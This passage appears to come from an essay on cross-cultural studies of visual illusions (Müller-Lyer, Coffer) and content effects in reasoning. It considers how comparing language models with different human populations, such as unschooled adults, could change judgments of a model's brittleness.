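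The exclusion rules may have contributed to the original result. Segall and colleagues removed people who chose the line with outward-opening fins every time, reasoning that a careful viewer would sometimes choose the other. Someone who saw a very strong illusion could also answer this way. With this and similar rules, they excluded more than half of the participants in some groups. If they had kept everyone, the Zulu would have scored closer to the Western samples.

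Responses to other illusions may differ more between populations. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports on the Coffer illusion, a pattern that can be seen as rectangles or circles. Among British and American participants, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* extends the comparison between rural and urban people to many more illusions. Perception may therefore differ between populations even if the Müller-Lyer illusion is a poor example of it. But the Coffer pattern contains both shapes, so neither group makes an error, and the difference doesn't show that either group is more brittle.

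### What a different population could change

The evidence for differences in values is the strongest, because it comes from large representative samples in dozens of countries. There is also good evidence, from both Central Asia and West Africa, that unschooled adults often answer from experience when a question gives them an unfamiliar premise. There is only poor evidence that they can't reason from such premises, or that some societies don't see the Müller-Lyer illusion.

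None of these studies changed a conclusion about a model's brittleness by sampling a different culture. Atari and colleagues compared a model with dozens of populations, but on questions without right answers. Lampinen and colleagues measured how content affected accuracy in people and models, but their participants all lived in the United Kingdom. Luria, Scribner and Cole worked decades before language models existed.

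Comparing a model with unschooled adults on Lampinen's problems could make it look either robust or brittle, depending on the instructions. With a minimal prompt, these adults would probably be much less accurate when the premises clashed with experience, so a model with a moderate content effect would look robust by comparison. If the researchers said that the premises described a distant planet, the same adults might lose very little accuracy, and the model would look brittle. A fair test would also give the model both sets of instructions, because the distant-planet framing might reduce its content effect too.
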